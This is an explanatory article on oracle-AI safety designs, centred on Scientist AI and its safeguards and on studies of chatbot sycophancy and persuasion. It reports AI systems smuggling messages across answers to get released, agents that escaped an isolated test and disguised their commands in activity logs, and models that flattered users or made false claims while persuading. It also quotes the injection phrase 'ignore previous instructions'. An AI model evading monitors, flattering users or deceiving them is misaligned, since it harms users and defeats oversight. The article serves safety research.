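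For a simple probability, the set is a range. One end is the probability that would hold if the oracle gave no information, and the other is the self-consistent value that people would reach by asking, reacting and asking again. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, a company's profit is 6 if nobody reads a prediction, and repeated announcements bring it to 10.5, so the oracle would report "between 6 and 10.5". If the answer cannot affect the outcome, the range shrinks to a single number and the oracle behaves like an ordinary forecaster.

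In the bank example, the answer depends on how likely a run would be without a forecast. If that probability is 20%, the oracle reports 10% to 20%. At 59% it reports 10% to 59%, and at 61% it reports 61% to 90%. A tiny error in estimating this probability could therefore turn a mostly reassuring answer into an alarming one.

The simple range also relies on the assumption that readers never react more extremely to a range than they would to some single value within it. The preprint gives a counterexample in which a start-up's founder finds ambiguity unsettling. With no forecast, the start-up has a 40% chance of success, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%. The basic procedure then gives an awkward set that runs from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. Including all the self-consistent forecasts gives a range of 10% to 90%, which treats them equally but is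 too wide to help the founder decide anything.

The hardest requirement is knowing how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Each real announcement shows only the reaction to that announcement, and the preprint leaves open how to estimate the others. Still, a range has a practical advantage over a single counterfactual number because it shows readers how much their own reactions might matter.

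### Choosing from a short list

None of these methods restricts how long an answer can be, and a long answer can contain a persuasive argument or malicious software. To prevent this, a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a limited list of answers that its operators drew up in advance. An engineer might list 32 alloys and ask which will last longest in a turbine. She can check that no item on such a short list could be a dangerous message, and naming an alloy leaves little room for persuasion.

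People do read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, and they reward it according to how well its choice turns out. Each episode ends after one answer, and the reward covers only that answer. An oracle that maximizes only its current reward gains nothing by being helpful today so that people will trust it next month, or by splitting a message across several answers.

Giving an answer must also not change which answer is best. The alloy question meets this condition because the oracle's answer does not affect how the metal behaves. The question "which of these ten shares will rise most?" fails it. If enough investors buy whichever share the oracle names, several of the ten answers could each prove correct, and the oracle could pick among them for any reason. Driving directions also fail, because drivers who follow them change the traffic.

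The low-bandwidth design therefore excludes many questions about markets and crowds, and any question whose possible answers the operators cannot list. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose among 32 alloys but cannot invent a new one or write a contract. It can answer some questions that the counterfactual design excludes, such as which of five plans to follow, because the operators can carry out the chosen plan and judge the result.

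### When short answers add up

A choice among 32 options carries 5 bits of information, since $2^5 = 32$. An engineer choosing among 1,024 possible designs needs 10 bits, and she might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. But the two answers can combine in $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ ways, and some combinations may be harmful even if each half has been checked and found harmless. If one combination would persuade people to release both oracles, and the oracles would get far greater rewards once released, each oracle has a reason to supply its half.

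Armstrong and O'Rorke propose checking each half separately. The operators run one oracle, verify its answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the next. This works for a mechanic who asks which of 32 components has failed and then which of 32 replacements fits, because the mechanic can confirm the fault before asking about the replacement. It does not work for the two halves of a password if the lock can only check the whole password.

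The difficulty goes back to the early Oxford proposal that an oracle should answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* conceded that every additional answer is another opportunity to pass a secret message. With three options each, twenty answers can form about 3.5 billion different sequences. Letting the oracle give a probability to three significant figures increases the risk of each answer, though it may reduce the number of follow-up questions. Even under a strict limit, the content of the answers can steer people. An oracle that truthfully answers yes or no when asked whether various technologies are feasible could influence which ones a country develops.

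A proof sketch on a web forum took the objection further. In it, an oracle answers yes-or-no questions correctly until people trust it completely, then uses its later answers to spell out a plan that serves its own aims, one bit at a time. A commenter asked why anyone would pose questions like "is the first bit 1?", and the objection is fairly weak against an oracle whose goals concern only its current answer. It is much stronger if the person asking has the harmful plan. Such a person could obtain a one-kilobyte malicious program from about 8,000 yes-or-no answers, which a simple script could collect in an afternoon.

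## Scientist AI: a system that answers only with probabilities

A counterfactual oracle is still rewarded based on real events, so its operators have to make sure that no answer influences the events they use to grade it. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would do without such rewards. It would learn from a fixed collection of records and answer with probabilities. Nothing that happened after it gave an answer would be used to reward or penalize it in training.

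In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported initial funding of $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design much more fully and gives a theorem about its safety.

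Bengio and colleagues worry about how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, who have aims and sometimes scheme to achieve them. It then learns from rewards for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can give a system goals that nobody specified, which they call implicit agency. Flattery is a mild example, and resistance to being shut down would be a serious one. An overview on LawZero's research page divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two.

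### Separating claims from facts

Before training, a program rewrites the source texts as records of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a source said something at a given time, and the program uses this label for almost everything people write. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025" is true even though the claim itself is false.

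Scientist AI therefore has to learn to explain why a person wrote something, whereas a chatbot does well in early training if it predicts what the person would write next. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The training procedure requires the possible explanations of that statement to include "the product is safe" as well as others, such as "the company wants to sell it". The system then weighs these explanations against everything else in its records, such as test results and injury reports. A user could ask whether the company would call the product safe and get a probability of 99%, then ask whether the product is safe and get 40%.

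Bengio and colleagues expect these explanations to rely mainly on facts, because one fact can account for many statements. If a drug causes rashes, doctors in several countries, patients on forums and the manufacturer's leaflet will all mention rashes. This expectation is plausible for drugs, where trials and measurements tie the word "causes" to something outside the text. It is less secure for a claim about what a politician secretly intended, which nobody can measure. For such claims, the system might learn to report what well-informed people tend to say and label it as truth. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that developers need to test, for instance by checking whether the probability stays the same when someone paraphrases or translates the statement. They do not promise that the system will find the truth about moral questions.

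### A number for every statement

The Predictor, a neural network, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is an acceptable statement. "Red is the best colour" is not, until someone rewrites it as a fact about a person's preferences. Training pushes the Predictor's answer towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

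Here $D_n$ is the collection of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a starting set of beliefs that covers a vast range of possible explanations of the world and favours short ones. $P_n$ is what an ideal reasoner with those starting beliefs would conclude from the records. No computer can calculate it exactly for interesting questions, so the Predictor only approximates it.

The Predictor can answer directly or with the help of a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. For the statement "this bridge will close within five years", the Explainer might propose "the steel is corroding" and "heavy traffic will increase". The Predictor estimates how likely these are and what follows from them, and the system averages over several such sets. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

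Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident falsehoods. They prove that if training converges as they assume, it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be almost certain of something when the ideal reasoner is not. They accept that a few such cases may remain after any finite amount of training.

This system's answers can convey far more than the short lists of a low-bandwidth oracle, even though a probability looks like a similarly narrow channel. The system can return the Explainer's statements along with the number, and a well-chosen list of reasons can persuade people. To show that the format sacrifices no capability, Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor can in principle do what a language model does, since someone can give it the beginning of a text and ask how probable each possible next word is. This also means that a user with unrestricted access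 could extract a harmful text one word at a time, much as with a long series of yes-or-no answers. Safety therefore has to come from the training and from the layer that controls which numbers are released.

### Training that ignores consequences

Under the training rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have, or are expected to have, once people receive them. The Predictor can still forecast those effects. For example, it could estimate how depositors would react to a published warning about their bank, but causing a bank run would not improve its score.

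The rule excludes some ordinary practices. A company breaks it by trying out two versions on its customers and keeping the one that attracts fewer complaints, and a team breaks it by choosing between versions based on which one's published forecasts came true. Developers may add what they observe after release to the records for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that the current Predictor gains nothing by influencing those records, but its successor would still learn from a world that the current one's answers had helped to shape.

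The 2012 Oxford researchers asked how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built and whose goals were unknown. Bengio and colleagues instead want to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences. The operators would then not have to outwit a system that is trying to get out. If the training fails, they face the same containment problem, possibly with fewer restrictions in place, because the design allows the surrounding software to run searches and use other tools.

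They also define consequence invariance mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given everything that happened before the Predictor's release, training must treat the Predictor the same way as a copy in which the labels of those futures are swapped. Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor that favoured position 5 could move the counter there by forecasting steps to the right when it was below 5 and steps to the left when it was above. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right cannot do this, because it would have to steer the counter equally strongly towards −5.

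It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. An election or a takeover bid is much less symmetrical than a counter on a line. Bengio and colleagues also concede that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

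### When the system withholds an answer

Between the Predictor and the user is a deployment layer, which is code that people can inspect. The designers specify a harmful event $H$, such as a large outbreak of a laboratory-made disease. Before releasing an answer, the layer asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if the answer goes out ($p_1$) and if the system stays silent ($p_0$). It then compares the two on the log-odds scale:

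$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If $\Delta$ is at or above a threshold, $\alpha$, the system outputs "no prediction".

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 0.5% if it releases the answer. The log-odds are about −6.91 and −5.29, so $\Delta$ is about 1.61, meaning the odds of harm rise roughly fivefold. The system withholds the answer if its threshold is 1 but releases it if the threshold is 2.

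On this scale, the rule is strict when an answer makes a rare disaster more likely, but lenient when the risk is already high. A rise from 30% to 30.4% adds the same 0.4 percentage points, but $\Delta$ is only 0.02. Even a rise from 30% to 50% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.85, so a threshold of 1 would let that answer through.

Several acceptable answers can also add up to an unacceptable risk. If ten answers each have a $\Delta$ of 0.5, all of them pass a threshold of 1. If their effects accumulate, the total is 5, which raises the probability of a harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget for all its answers, but they leave the details to later work. The deployment layer's questions about harm can also include the history of earlier questions, if the operators keep one.

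The rule treats not answering as the safe choice, which is often wrong in a hospital. If a doctor asks whether two drugs interact dangerously and gets no answer, the patient may be worse off. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

The deployment layer also handles self-fulfilling predictions. When several forecasts would each come true if published, it chooses one using written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, this would presumably mean publishing 10%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which proposes answering with ranges, suggests giving the harm estimate as a range too. The layer would then use the upper end of that range, and could release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

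### The safety theorem

The deployment layer relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would disable the safeguard. The theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the safeguard raises the log-odds of $H$ over the whole period of use by more than a limit the designers have set. The increase is measured against a system that never answers anything.

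They sort all possible Predictors into groups with a similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal reasoner's. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks have random settings. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

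If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long, since it only averages over the groups. It is harder to show that $C$ and $R$ are small. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem doesn't provide a figure, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be calculated directly in practice.

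Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and $H$ is severe psychological harm to a number of previously healthy users. They suppose the Predictor would have to pass 100 harmful messages for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

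The tiny number comes entirely from assuming that errors are independent, but a neural network's errors are often related. Networks generalise from one case to the next, and this includes their mistakes. A Predictor that had learned to rate flattery as harmless might pass all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1% of Predictors had learned this, the dangerous share would be 1%.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous, and argue that it must also be rare. They require questions about harm to make up a substantial part of training, which offers some protection because a broad misjudgement would raise the loss and further training would tend to correct it. Experiments are needed to find out how well this works for a subtle misjudgement.

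The argument for a small $C$ rests on consequence invariance. Training never receives a signal about what a Predictor's answers cause, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a Predictor easy to train also makes it dangerous. The theorem assumes that this effect is limited. The wider argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the starting beliefs or the records to steer the result.

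Developers could try to refute these assumptions by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that dangerous Predictors are not rare, but a search that found none would not prove they are rare. A network with random settings almost never has a loss as low as a well-trained one, so the share of dangerous Predictors before training is hardest to measure in the low-loss groups, which matter most for a finished product.

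Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about $C$. With enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal reasoner's, so if the ideal reasoner is safe behind the deployment layer, the Predictor is too. The result does not cover how the Predictor behaves earlier in training. Someone must also show that honest answers that each pass the threshold do not together cause serious harm.

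### What Bengio and colleagues exclude

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. The deployment layer may withhold an answer that would help an attacker, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. It measures danger by what the ideal reasoner would believe given the records, and that belief may be false. If a new solvent is toxic but nothing in the records suggests so, the ideal reasoner will underestimate the harm and the system will release a recipe that uses the solvent. The Predictor still counts as safe under the theorem's definition. The designers could also choose the wrong $H$. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

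Nobody has a finished algorithm for rewriting the sources, which is the first step in the process and the biggest practical gap. Bengio and colleagues specify what the algorithm must achieve but leave the method open. It would have to attribute an enormous quantity of text correctly, and if it mislabelled a rumour as a measurement, the rumour would enter training as a fact. The rewriting should give some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document that the system reads. For example, the words "ignore previous instructions" would become a record that somebody wrote them. An attack on the rewriting program itself could still succeed.

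A network may also hold information that never appears in its answers. The Explainer helps when that information can be put into words, because it has to state the reasons behind a prediction and the Predictor has to assign those reasons consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

### Building an agent around the Predictor

Gwern's economic argument against tool AIs also applies to Scientist AI, since customers who want a task done may not pay for a probability. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or inspectable code can supply the agency by choosing the goals and proposing the actions, while the Predictor estimates the results. The system could also run searches, provided that they serve to make the current answer more accurate and do not train the Predictor to steer events.

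Lu and Bengio describe how this might work for a software patch. An agent proposes to install it, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The deployment layer then approves the patch, sends it for human review or blocks it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system is an agent and leave its safety to future work.

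According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to use Scientist AI first to evaluate the actions of other companies' agents, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that are too risky. Bengio told reporters in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI cannot reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and that if it is equally intelligent, there seems to be little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. The second objection is stronger for someone designing a system from scratch than for a company that already sells an agent and wants to make it safer.

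Even a perfect Predictor needs an accurate description of the action it is judging. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test that was meant to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio report that the agents had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record would assess the wrong command. Lu and Bengio therefore want other controls around the Predictor, including strict limits on what an agent can access and a separate monitor that receives copies of its actions through a one-way channel.

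Experiments with other prediction-based guardrails give mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, agents that receive them as information and agents whose actions the predictions constrain. When predictions served only as information, the safety score of an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while that of one based on GPT-5.6-Terra rose by 2.6 points. Constraints improved safety more, raising Qwen's score to 85.1 and Terra's by 5.8 points, but task completion fell by about one point for Qwen and 4.7 for Terra. Replacing the prediction model did not remove this trade-off. These results support LawZero's plan to let the guardrail block actions instead of only advising the agent, though they also suggest that customers' agents will finish fewer tasks.

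### Plans for a working system

Bengio and colleagues report no experiment, and no published result from a trained Scientist AI was known by December 2026. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero has much more money than it started with. Canada and Germany are backing it with C$300 million, which will help pay for more researchers and for computing infrastructure in Canada (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The chipmaker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says will help it train and evaluate core components of the system.

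It is unclear how closely the first products will follow the published design. TRT World reported in 2025 that LawZero would use open-source AI models to train its system. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although they think retraining one on rewritten sources could provide evidence about the method. Retraining would be a cheaper way to demonstrate the method, but the model would start with whatever goals it had absorbed from human text.

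## ChatGPT as general adviser: how answers influence the people who ask

Under the training rule proposed for Scientist AI, a company may not reward a system for what happens after people read its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI did more or less the opposite with ChatGPT by adding users' approval to the rewards. Within days it had to withdraw the updated model because the model had begun to flatter users. The 2012 Oxford researchers worried about an oracle persuading its operators, but the users of a public chatbot are the people most exposed to its influence.

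An adviser can change someone's mind on one question, become a source they depend on for many, or give the same advice to a very large number of people. Researchers have measured persuasion on single questions in large experiments. For dependence, the studies described below measured warning signs but did not follow individuals as their habits formed. These studies contain only conjectures about what happens when millions of people receive the same advice.

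### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

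A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons is useful. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this new signal, together with changes to memory and fresher training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

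The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI's own description is more worrying, since the company said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

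OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

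The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured approval, so a model trained to win approval would score better on it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A forecasting oracle is rewarded only after the facts are known, whereas a thumbs-up rating comes from the person the answer has just influenced.

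### Advice that takes the user's side

The sycophancy extended beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put personal questions to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On average, the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When the questions described harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the user's action 47% of the time.

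These rates measure which way a model leans when it takes a side. For the general advice questions and the harmful conduct, Cheng and colleagues left out answers that took no explicit position. The median model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. For the Reddit posts, the models had to reply with a bare verdict, so they could not hedge (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, an earlier preprint with the same title). The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

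Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a version instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

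The effects were larger when the quarrel was imaginary. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people read about a quarrel, imagined that they were the person at fault and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Approval raised their sense of being right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In letters they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

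All of these comparisons set approval against disapproval, with no group that received neutral advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone in a real conflict later failed to apologise.

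### Persuasion on political questions

Flattery pushes people further in a direction they already favour. Moving them towards a view they do not hold is a harder test, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which had been instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

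GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Fitting the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims passed an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 points less accurate. OpenAI had changed only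 the later stages of training between the two, so an ordinary update can make a chatbot more convincing and less reliable.

The false claims may be a side effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, however, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and false claims gave no additional benefit. Perhaps models make more false claims when they have to keep producing facts because they start to run out of true ones.

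A user who asks ChatGPT about rent control normally wants an explanation, but the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. The results therefore show how persuasive a chatbot can be if its owner, or someone else who controls its instructions, wants it to be. This does not require a large company. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

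### Against debaters and professional fundraisers

Some of the same researchers then asked whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several groups of human persuaders. The preprint, which first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

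The AI models moved opinion by about 12.9 points, more than any of the human groups. Ordinary paid volunteers moved it by 4.7 points. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the top tenth moved opinion by 7.2 points. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

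Forty-three of the debaters then used a coaching tool to practise against the system that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what the system would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

One experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. The bonus was small and people had only just been given it, so the result is little evidence of whether AI could persuade them to set up a regular donation or change their vote.

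### Coming to depend on the system

Cheng and colleagues have indirect evidence on whether people who are persuaded by a chatbot once come to rely on it for every decision. After a single conversation with the agreeable model, people trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. If they acted on that preference, the people a system flattered would gradually become regular users. But this is a stated intention, which is weaker evidence than a record of people returning.

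OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations has in some cases made its sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Resetting an oracle after each question, as the Oxford researchers proposed, would remove the system's memory but wouldn't change the user's habit of asking it questions.

Evidence from real use comes from a different chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai for signs of "situational disempowerment", meaning that a person's beliefs are false, or that their value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. The definition leaves out harmless reliance, such as that of someone who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars, but still knows where they are and goes where they want.

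The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without showing them to staff, to rate three risks:

- reality distortion, where a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that people are persecuting them;
- value judgment distortion, where someone leaves a moral verdict to the system, such as whether a partner is "toxic";
- action distortion, where someone hands over a personal decision or action, for instance by sending a romantic message exactly as the system wrote it.

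Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 of the conversations it studied from one week in December 2025 had a severe potential for reality distortion. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, gives corresponding figures of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health. The Decoder estimates that 76,000 conversations a day have severe reality distortion potential, assuming a total of roughly 100 million a day.

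These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers saw only single transcripts and usually could not tell what the person believed or did next. They did find some cases of actual harm, including people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, some of whom used phrases like "it wasn't me".

Because severe cases are rare, small classification errors can also distort their measured rates. The blog theslowai reports that the automated classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. But if a classifier wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000, nearly two thirds of the cases behind the 1-in-1,300 figure would be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the reported rate too low.

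Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. They could not establish why. The users who gave ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust chatbots with more personal matters. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than usual. A model trained on such ratings, which had caused trouble for OpenAI, would therefore be rewarded for some of the conversations that worried Anthropic's researchers.

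Neither this study nor Cheng's experiments followed the same people for months to see whether they consulted friends less or lost confidence in their own judgment. Until researchers do that, it will be hard to distinguish people whom the system made dependent from people who were already struggling when they turned to it.

### The same advice for everyone

People who all ask one chatbot about their marital quarrels share its errors, whereas many of the errors in advice from different friends cancel out across the population. A change to the chatbot can also alter the advice for all of them quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that changed how it weighted its rewards, and within two days a service with 500 million weekly users was giving more flattering advice. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote of its responsibility to adjust, "with so many people depending on a single system for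 guidance".

Advice can also stop working when too many people follow it, as driving directions do when every driver receives the same ones. Suppose ChatGPT advises every job applicant to ask for 10% more than the first offer. This may work for the first thousand people, but once employers expect the request, they can lower their first offers. No test on a single user would detect this, because the effect depends on how many others follow the advice.

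A chatbot that has the same tendency with every user can still lead them to different opinions. If both halves of a couple describe the same argument to a sycophantic chatbot, it may tell each of them that the other is at fault, which might lead to more quarrels rather than more agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the opposite possibility in politics. A company whose chatbot argued readily for some positions and refused to argue for others could tilt public debate, even if everyone had equal access to it.

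All of this is still conjecture. The experiments compare individuals who received different answers, so they are poorly suited to showing what happens when nearly everyone receives similar ones. Cheng's survey of 11 models comes closest, since it suggests that switching to a competitor would not necessarily get someone a more critical adviser, but it did not examine what happened to the population that took the advice.

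### How much would happen anyway?

One reason for scepticism is that the effects fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of talking to an AI about politics had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. People who had given more to charity after talking to the AI were no longer detectably more generous. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

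These results suggest that the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. That is less reassuring for people who consult an adviser every week, because a new conversation could renew the effect before the last one has faded. The researchers leave repeated conversations to future work, so these results don't show whether the effects add up. The small effect that lasted makes it unlikely that participants were simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

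Another reason for caution is that the participants were paid. People rarely spend ten minutes discussing a randomly chosen policy with a machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would do so outside a survey. Their participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which suggests some interest, though they had still signed up for a study. This objection is much weaker for personal advice, because users bring their quarrels to chatbots without being paid, and the conversations in Anthropic's study came from ordinary use.

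It is hard to say whether chatbots are worse than human advisers. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with popular Reddit answers and newspaper columnists, who are strangers with no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A friend might well have taken the person's side too. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The reply influenced both groups about equally, so flattery from a friend could do similar damage. Chatbots differ from friends mainly in that they are available at any hour and people may think they are impartial. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective.

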